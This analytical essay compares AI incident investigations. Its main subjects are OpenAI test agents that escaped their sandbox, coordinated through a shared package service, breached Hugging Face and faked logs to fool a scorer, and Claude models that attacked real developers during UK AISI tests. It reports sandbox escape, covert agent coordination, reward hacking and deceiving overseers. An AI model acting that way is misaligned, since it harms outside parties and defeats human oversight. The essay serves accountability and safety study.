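Anthropic now says that dropping the exercises was probably a mistake that made Mythos 5 less well behaved. It had some warning of the general danger, because its published assessment of the model reported that it sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Of the Anthropic cases, this one therefore comes closest to unwillingness. But the exercises were early versions of doubtful quality, there were some signs that they made the model lazy, and the safety tests showed only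 a small difference between the two versions of the model. The later comparison used a broader set of exercises, so it doesn't prove that the few available at the time would have prevented the PyPI attack. On this evidence, Anthropic accepted a risk that it had underestimated, partly for convenience.

UK AISI staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Staff hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that instruction had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. The institute writes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

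Hand's formula shows how this happens. Suppose that controlling an agent's internet access costs $50,000 a year, and that an attack on an outsider would do $2 million of damage. If a weak model has a 1% yearly chance of carrying one out, the expected harm is $20,000 a year, and leaving the access open is defensible. If a stronger model raises the chance to 5%, the expected harm is $100,000, and leaving it open has become negligent, even though the safeguard costs the same and nobody has made a new decision.

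This kind of failure doesn't fit neatly under any of the causes, but it is closest to a mistake. The equipment worked as intended, and the error was in UK AISI's estimate of the danger. Inability wasn't the cause, because the institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The failure would count as unwillingness in the strict sense only if somebody had considered the risk of the newer models and chosen to leave the access open, and the institute's account doesn't mention anyone doing so.

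OpenAI's disclosure came on 21 July, four days before the behaviour at UK AISI began, and it prompted Anthropic to search its own records. UK AISI could have paused its tests that week, and it arguably bears some responsibility for not looking at them again. Four days is a short time for a public body to change its procedures, but the warning was about exactly this kind of test, and the people who received it were specialists.

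Afterwards, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and began searching its old records for attacks it might have missed. It had scanned about 40,000 records by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing about two months after the incident, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and redesigned exercises. Its October post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default, so they can no longer apply an old judgement to a new model without re-examining it.

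## OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face: all the causes in one incident

OpenAI's disclosure of a much larger attack led Anthropic to search its own records. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the Claude models, these agents had to get past a working barrier, and they did.

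OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

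The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives software with a specified weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI connected the sandboxes to an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's service for storing software packages. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, so the sandboxes had an indirect connection to it.

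### From a missing file to a message board

The trouble began during ordinary training on 8 May, when an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the online files it needed. It tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind on the service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. More agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. None of this required hacking, because OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials that let them write to the service.

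By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. At about the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and saw an agent using the board.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test exploited another flaw, previously unknown, to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

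The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised user and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control, and they took the service offline. Over the next two days, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the flaw it knew about and reported that flaw to JFrog. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July.

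### Six days in July

Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), an agent reached the internet again. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of ExploitGym tests, and some soon found a different way to leave messages on the rebuilt service. METR traces the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

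By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A few assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents with little time left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the group something.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials publicly exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day agents used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to start running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

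Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the attack because the agents had also been attacking OpenAI. On 19 July, an alarm about unusual use of credentials led staff to the ExploitGym runs, in which agents were taking administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. This was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

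### Past a barrier that worked

On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory. This is circumvention in the full sense, because the agent got past a barrier that had just stopped it.

The message board is a weaker example because the agents went against OpenAI's intention more than they got past a barrier. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but it had connected them all to one shared service, Artifactory, which METR understands was never designed to stop its users from communicating.

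According to OpenAI, the agents kept looking for ways round restrictions because of their training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when an automatic grader accepts the result. The reward makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. If the grader checks only the result, it also rewards cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw in the testing setup, copied the hidden original and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools couldn't set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

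Reward hacking can lead to circumvention because a model may be able to raise its score by getting past a sandbox wall as well as by solving a difficult programming problem, and the grader does not distinguish between the two. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack and found that probing of the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply.

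That model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to it and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The prototype had also trained during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open. The unrepaired gaps of May and June let a few agents out, and they may also have given the model practice. OpenAI has not reported training a copy without those episodes, so nobody can yet say how much difference they made.

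The impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. A never-solved task was therefore

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. But METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved as intended, which would be at least 269 tasks. If that is right, models must have obtained some of their "correct" answers in another way, and OpenAI's grader would not have detected this because it checked only the flag. The estimate could also be too high.

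OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the board, and that its agents rarely gave up. Anthropic's research model, by contrast, always abandoned a broken exercise once it had permission to quit. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken, but it has not reported how its July agents would have responded to permission to quit.

Confusion about the rules explains little of the attack. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". A few agents refused to take part. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and found none that tried.

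### Why they wanted Hugging Face's data

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that most of them were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

The order of events favours METR's account. The agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of finding one another. This was about two days before they broke into Hugging Face. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the flag. METR and Redwood told Forlini that nearly all of the agents' effort went into making their flags look legitimate (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

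METR also examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning and did not check the results closely. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

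OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post from the same day, is closer to METR's view than the technical report is. It still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, but it adds that most agents already had the right flag and kept attacking because they wrongly thought it wasn't enough. OpenAI's version of the grader made no second check, so these agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

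The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the agents were trying to get the answers, keeping the answers off the internet would remove much of their reason to attack. If they were trying to deceive a scorer, hiding the answers would help little, and a stricter scorer might lead to more elaborate deception.

The attempt to deceive the scorer also matters to investigators because the agents tampered with evidence. They learned to make the record show one command when a different one had run. About 7% of the records METR examined contained such fakes, and the ones it found were small, obvious tests. The agents seem to have been thinking about the automatic scorer and hardly at all about the human readers who relied on the same records.

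### Decisions and lost warnings

OpenAI had deliberately switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. That is easy to defend in a test meant to measure full hacking ability, and Anthropic and UK AISI did the same.

The same argument does not cover every missing safeguard. The agents ran without the standing instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harm that come with OpenAI's products, and without the second model that its coding tool, Codex, offers to review risky actions before they happen. An instruction to leave other people's servers alone would not obviously stop an agent from attacking the practice target, though OpenAI has not said how its production instructions affect test scores.

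The lack of monitoring is even harder to excuse, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a human need not interfere with the test. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. According to an anonymous OpenAI employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. Zack Korman called it "irresponsible" not to watch a hacking test carefully. His company sells oversight of agents, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but he is right that a hacking test was an odd place to leave out monitoring.

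Leaving monitoring off by default is not quite the same as refusing to monitor, and neither report identifies anyone who considered monitoring these tests and decided against it. But OpenAI knew in general that its models could get out. The same employee said that related incidents "have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch the gaps.

The warnings of May, June and July failed in different ways. In late May a team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July security incident still did not know the board's significance, so they cannot have chosen to ignore it. The fault was in how OpenAI passed on warnings, and the company now says it is writing clearer rules about when staff must report such behaviour and to whom.

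The security staff's advice of 27 June was a decision, made after they had identified both the message board and its use as a stepping stone into the network. They may have thought the activity was normal for a hacking test, though OpenAI does not explain their reasoning. Their findings also seem not to have been passed on before the next alarm, because eight days later the leaders in charge were unaware that the board existed.

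OpenAI's decision to restart testing on 7 July comes closest to unwillingness. The people responsible already knew that agents had used a previously unknown flaw to seize control of the service connecting the sandboxes to the outside world. OpenAI fixed that flaw and resumed testing with the same service in the same position. It presumably believed the fix was enough, which would make the restart partly a mistake. But an agent that has just found one unknown flaw in a program may well find another, and the obvious precaution was to pause testing for longer. OpenAI accepted that risk with less information than it should have had.

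OpenAI's judgement of these episodes varies slightly between its two accounts. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter post that they "should have".

### Unknown flaws and familiar precautions

OpenAI can make a real case that it was unable to prevent the attack. The agents used several flaws in Artifactory and at Hugging Face that nobody could have repaired because nobody had found them. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. No training method known in July would have reliably kept such a persistent model within its limits. The anonymous employee told Booth that OpenAI was still "nowhere near" solving misalignment.

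However, engineers have long known that software contains undiscovered flaws, and they plan for it by putting several independent barriers in the way. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of two barriers. If the barriers are independent, the chance of getting through both is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

If both depend on the same service, an attacker who takes over that service gets past both, and the chance is close to 10% again. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, notes that the whole escalation ran through one piece of shared infrastructure with broader access than it needed.

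Jason Keirstead, a security executive quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, said that agents could have requested packages from an outside operator, who would place them in a read-only folder. He added that high-security tests commonly use a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI who has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. In her view, a sandbox connected to a package service was never truly sealed.

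These precautions have drawbacks. Some research tasks required browsing the web or installing packages that nobody could list in advance, and OpenAI says its stricter controls have slowed its research. But ExploitGym was a test of attack skills for a model that OpenAI had no plan to release, and a delay of a few weeks was very unlikely to end the product. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the sandboxes from Artifactory, and it later removed the service from that environment. As with xAI's paywall, this shows that stopping was possible, but not that a convenient replacement was ready.

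OpenAI also seems not to have applied its own best practice everywhere. On 1 July one of its engineers, Abhishek Bhardwaj, explained in a public talk why the company preferred small virtual machines to ordinary containers for isolating agents. He warned that models might try to take control of a system in an "overzealous" attempt to help. After the attack OpenAI made these virtual machines compulsory for all work in the research environment, which suggests some of that work had been running without them.

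The technical report suggests that the sandbox design was partly at fault, since two agents took control of the machine hosting their sandbox on 9 July. The Stack had concluded from OpenAI's first statements that the design was not the problem and that only the bridge to the package service had failed. A better package service would have closed the route the agents used, but the sandbox also needed a second barrier.

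The excuse that a flaw was unknown is weakest for the attack on OpenAI's own cluster, where the agents used a recently published Linux flaw on 19 July. OpenAI could have known about this flaw, but it does not say how long it had to install a fix, and a few days can be too short for a large network.

The setup of July 2026 fell short of best practice. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Booth that the world should prepare for models that defeat even best practice. That is a reasonable fear about future systems, but it doesn't excuse the July 2026 setup.

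### Testing the missing safeguards afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using the production version of Codex with its standing instructions could cut the rate to less than 1% of the rate under the lighter instructions used in research. Elsewhere, OpenAI credits ChatGPT's production setup with a similar, hundredfold drop. The company also ran its action reviewer over records from the attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

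These results are encouraging, and they came from safeguards that already existed, but OpenAI calls them preliminary and gives neither the starting rate nor the number of runs. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some misbehavior when tens of thousands of agents are running. If it had cut the 1,200 agents on the board to 12, those 12 could still have shared anything one of them discovered, and a single agent found the first Hugging Face credentials. The drop might be more than a hundredfold, because a board with 12 members offers less help and less pressure to join.

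OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitors it had by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its ability to detect exactly this kind of behaviour after studying the attack, so this result does not show what the monitors of early July would have caught. They would probably have caught something, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

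Somebody would also have had to act on an alarm. OpenAI received one on 27 June and let the run continue. It now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule may therefore be as important as the better monitor.

The table applies the four questions to the main barriers as they stood in early July.

| Barrier | Did a workable version exist? | Was it in place? | How did it fail? | Would a known stronger one have held? |
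|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on internet access | Yes | Yes, but with a link to the package service | Agents got round it through unknown flaws | Probably, with read-only packages or a second independent barrier |
| Separation between agents | Yes | Not on the shared service | Agents simply left messages | Separate storage would have closed this channel |
| Training the model to respect limits | Not reliably | In part | By itself; some training rewarded the opposite | No reliable method was known |
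| Classifiers against hacking | Yes | No, deliberately | Not used | Yes, but they would have blocked the test |
| Production instructions and action reviewer | Yes | No | Not used | Probably in most runs |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Yes | No | Not used | It would probably have raised an alarm |
| Staff response to alarms | Yes | Yes | Staff misjudged some warnings and did not pass on others | Keeping the tests off after 5 July would have prevented this attack |

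### Rare accident or predictable failure?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Critics think it was foreseeable. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Zvi Mowshowitz described "a total lack of oversight" after months of escapes and warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* makes a similar case using OpenAI's own dates.

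Some of the critics' evidence is second-hand. The Stack cites a *Financial Times* report that people had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, about an agent that left notes on escaping the company's constraints and earlier tests in which monitoring had been disconnected. Reuters could not establish whether these episodes were connected to the July attack. These reports do not show which executive heard which warning.

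OpenAI's own chronology is more damaging. ExploitGym had said that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. All three factors were already present in late June, when agents on the same test took over the same service. Agents in an unrelated training run had also used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face on 26 May, although OpenAI has found no evidence that the earlier incident led to the later attack and may have discovered it only during its investigation.

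In April, OpenAI could fairly have called such an attack unexpected, because nobody had publicly documented hundreds of separate agents organising themselves to break into a company. But a safety team needed to expect that agents which had broken out of a test in June would try again in July, when OpenAI gave them the same test with the same package service attached. It did not need to predict the message board's 70,000 entries or the choice of victim, and predicting the attack in that detail would have been remarkable.

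## How the six cases compare, and why investigators disagree

An AI system got past a working barrier that its own developer had set up in only one of the six cases, the attack on Hugging Face. In the other five, the main safeguard was missing, failed by itself or was defeated by human attackers.

| Case | Safeguard missing or defeated | Was it available? | Who decided | What the system did | Quality of the evidence |
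|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, 2018 | Second operator and second automatic brake | Operator, yes; brake, after some months of work | Uber's self-driving division | Behaved as designed | Strong, from a federal investigation |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Block on undressing real people | Almost certainly | xAI; nobody outside knows who approved the launch | Did what users asked | Good on the images, poor on decisions |
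| ChatGPT and suicidal users, 2025 | Reliable training for long chats; a pause after repeated warnings | Training, no; pause, probably | OpenAI, for the pause | Broke its own rules as conversations grew | Long transcripts, mostly as lawyers selected them |
| Jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Classifiers, which people got past | Perfect ones, no | Anthropic, which released it expecting jailbreaks | Did what the attackers asked | Good expert tests, but the government's reasons are secret |
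| Claude's attacks during tests, 2026 | Isolation from the internet | Yes | Nobody at Anthropic; staff at UK AISI | Attacked real targets and explained away the signs | Strong on the models, though mostly from the organisations involved |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Sandbox, which agents got past; monitoring | Monitoring, yes; a stronger sandbox, probably | OpenAI, which restarted the tests | Broke out and worked together | Strong on the agents, weak on decisions |

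These cases are notorious and unusually well documented, so they can't show how common each cause is. They are more useful for showing which causes tend to occur together.

### Limits, choices and convenient mistakes

The most common combination is a technical limit followed by a decision to go ahead. Uber could not make its alarms reliable, OpenAI could not keep ChatGPT's training effective throughout very long conversations, and Anthropic could not make Fable immune to jailbreaks. The companies responded to these limits very differently. Anthropic warned that people would get past its classifiers, while Uber cut the number of people in the car. OpenAI may not have understood its limit in time.

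When a developer says that nobody could have made a component reliable, it is usually right about that component. The next question is what else stood between the component and the public. Grok differs from the other cases because xAI has never identified a technical limit that would explain the December launch.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made circumvention possible by choosing to restart its tests with the same package service in the same position. This is only one case, but there is reason to expect more like it, because people design every barrier and decide that it is good enough to rely on. The agents' ingenuity doesn't make that decision any better or worse. UK AISI, which describes its test conditions as "deliberately permissive", made a similar choice that gave agents a route to real targets with no barrier to get round.

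Anthropic's own incidents show how a real mistake can look like the whole cause. On 30 July Anthropic reported that a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connected. Closing the connection would have prevented every incident. Anthropic also reported that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real company. It called this "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. Replays later showed that the same model usually carried on. If Anthropic had fixed the connection and stopped investigating, it would have kept a false impression of its models.

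### Which causes leave a trace

Circumvention is the easiest cause to establish for anyone who holds the logs. One entry shows the barrier blocking a connection, and a later one shows the system on the other side. Outsiders rarely have the logs, but they can test some claims of inability by attacking every leading product and seeing whether any withstands the attacks, as UK AISI did with jailbreaks.

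Investigators need internal messages, approvals and interviews to establish unwillingness or mistake, because a monitor that is off looks the same in the logs whether a manager refused to pay for it, an engineer thought it was on, or nobody had considered it. Uber's is the only one of the six cases in which outsiders know of a written warning that reached senior executives before the harm and named the remedy, and even there the executives had only five days to act.

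Logs may also become less trustworthy as agents learn to fake them. Some agents did so in July. In October METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as strongly as they protect their most critical security systems.

Companies' incident report forms can also influence the diagnosis. Sidhu and colleagues compared several. The European Commission's draft includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves definitive root causes to a later report. The OECD's framework distinguishes between AI as a direct cause and AI as a contributing factor, and offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. A company could answer the Commission's question truthfully by writing only about its model, without mentioning that a manager had turned down a safeguard.

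### What each side would like the cause to be

A company under investigation would rather report a technical limit or unexpected model behavior than a choice, because a choice leads to questions about who made it. OpenAI's description of the July attack as a rare confluence of events suits the company for this reason. Plaintiffs need to show that the company made a choice. Adam Raine's father told a Senate panel that his son's death was "avoidable" and accused OpenAI of putting speed and market share before young people's safety, according to Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025). The two sides may both be sincere, since people who built a product remember how hard the problems were, while the family of someone who died sees the precautions nobody took.

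Politicians reading OpenAI's account of the July incident also emphasised different causes. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, criticised a choice. He called it reckless to keep testing after staff had detected bad behaviour, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. A letter from Rep. Casar's office instead criticised something closer to a mistake, citing "significant security errors", including improper sandboxing, by OpenAI and the makers of the software it relied on.

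Safety researchers tend to look first at the model, with good reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that the remedy depends on why the model misbehaved. Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the software faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs something stronger and more expensive. But studying the model's motives may not explain why nobody was watching it.

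A party's interest in an explanation doesn't refute it, but an admission against interest deserves more weight. Anthropic's move from blaming a configuration error to blaming misalignment is therefore fairly credible, because a configuration error is easy to fix and was partly the work of an outside firm, whereas misalignment is a defect in the product Anthropic sells. The new diagnosis also supported a policy Anthropic already favoured, since the company cites the difficulty of testing alignment as one reason for supporting a slower, coordinated pace of AI development.

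Anthropic also changed its wording, from "motivated reasoning" on 31 August to "biased reasoning" nine days later. The new term doesn't imply that the model had a motive. The change could reflect scientific caution or a wish to sound less alarming, and the published evidence fits both.

### Judging a decision after the disaster

Even an investigator with no stake in the result knows the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known conflict, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. He first told some readers which outcome had supposedly happened. Whichever one he named, they rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

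Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested a question much closer to negligence law in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. A second group read matching evidence, learned that a flood had happened, and judged whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. Only 24% of the first group wanted the precaution, but 57% of the second found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference. The participants were not professional investigators and read only a short file, so the effect may be larger or smaller in AI incidents, but there is little reason to think its direction would change.

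The effect matters because Hand's formula depends on the probability of harm before the event. Everyone who now reads about the alarm at OpenAI on 27 June knows what happened two weeks later, but the staff on call did not. Suppose they had handled 300 alarms that quarter and only this one came before a serious attack. To judge them fairly, an investigator would need to read the other 299 as well.

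Hindsight is a reason to prefer evidence written down before the harm. The Uber manager's email is evidence of this kind, and so is OpenAI's discovery, before it restarted its tests on 7 July, that somebody had taken control of the package service. An investigator could also give outside engineers the file as it stood on 7 July, with the names changed, mixed with files from other restarts that went well. If most of the engineers would have kept the tests off, the criticism of OpenAI would no longer depend on knowing about Hugging Face. Nobody appears to have tried this with an AI incident.

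### Investigation by invitation

The August investigation of OpenAI by two METR staff and a Redwood researcher is the best outside account of an AI incident so far. OpenAI set most of its limits. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last of these. As METR explains, the agreement left out:

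- how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- the extent of the security compromise;
- OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

The data also covered a short period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of it came from 7 July or later. So it missed the May warnings and the takeover of OpenAI's own computers on 19 July.

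This scope largely determined which causes the investigators could find. They could describe the circumvention in great detail, but none of the seven questions concerned who had let the tests run without monitoring. The agreement sensibly included a question about whether a test full of impossible tasks had contributed, which it had, but no question about OpenAI's decision to give that test to tens of thousands of unmonitored agents.

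OpenAI first offered the team two days on its premises, then invited it back twice, for a total of six days. The first 285 or so records the team saw came from OpenAI's search for signs of an intrusion. On the last visit, the team received 1,196 records, including some it had already seen, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly, so a report written after two days would have been noticeably worse.

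The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own staff. The team therefore could not do replays on that model, the kind of evidence that had done most to overturn Anthropic's first diagnosis. It took no payment, but had free use of about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to read the records. Those models often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, which may have made the agents look better than they were.

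OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR could say whether important material was missing, and reported that none was, except where the text marked a gap. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which is important to any question about causes.

Critics mostly objected to the terms of the investigation rather than its findings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the investigation "incomplete and limited in scope", and reports Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report. Casar complained that the company had not released the logs he asked for. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Their point would hold even if OpenAI had never edited what investigators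 wrote, because a company that invites its investigators can withhold the next invitation.

METR defends the exercise as "an excellent precedent" and says that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable. Early access does help, because staff still remember what they did and the records still exist. The team also reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's technical report about the agents' goals, which suggests it didn't simply repeat the company's story. But OpenAI could have let the team in on the same day and allowed it to ask broader questions, including about decisions.

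Some of what was excluded has since been studied. In October METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. Their work tested how good the monitoring is but did not explain why the July tests ran without it.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for an investigation of its four incidents. METR can see records from outside the periods when the incidents happened, and employees may tell it confidential information. Anthropic had said in July that it was also discussing access to the models, which would let METR run its own replays. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic announced the signed agreement on 9 September, so the first eight weeks would have ended by early November. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes reviews of Anthropic's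 risk reports but no findings on the incidents. The list doesn't include everything METR publishes, and the work may be taking longer.

Investigators may also see evidence that they are not free to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. They had seen only the company's internal report, and expected later work to have different terms. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, but METR was able to disclose that it had done so. Neither document concerns the incidents, but if METR's findings on them are published on similar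 terms, readers may have to take some of the reasoning on trust.

In July, before either agreement, METR set out what it thinks a proper investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says companies should log all such incidents, and independent researchers should lead or closely review the investigation of the worst. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. That could help show whether the OpenAI model's weeks of practice on the first message board made any difference. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

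The proposal covers models more thoroughly than management, at least as The Decoder describes it. It includes which safeguards were active, but not who had declined the others. Staff interviews are already part of the proposal, so an investigator could easily ask about this.

### Do complex accidents have a root cause?

Anthropic had complete access to its models, staff and training data, but found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The behaviour appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on, so the company could not blame the training tasks directly. Many researchers in systems safety, the study of accidents in complex organisations, would say there was no root cause.

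The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his classic *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable, as Williams and Yampolskiy explain in applying his theory to AI. These accidents happen in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one spreads quickly to others. No single broken part explains such an accident, and the operators can't understand it while it is happening. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that when investigators trace a chain of events backwards, they choose more or less arbitrarily where to stop. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who writes about human error, likewise says a root cause is just the place where somebody stopped looking. Leveson would rather ask why the whole system of controls failed to keep behaviour within safe limits.

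Dekker and others add that looking for someone to blame makes people hide their mistakes. There is some evidence for this, though from a small sample. When Amy Edmondson studied eight hospital units in the 1990s, the better-led ones recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were less afraid to report them. Silence would do harm in AI too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many engineers already hold "blameless postmortems", reviews that look for lessons instead of culprits, and Anthropic invoked that practice in its July report.

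This seriously challenges any attempt to sort failures by cause, and the Hugging Face attack fits Perrow's description well. Impossible tasks, persistent agents and a shared package service were each manageable alone, but hardly anyone at OpenAI seems to have seen all three together.

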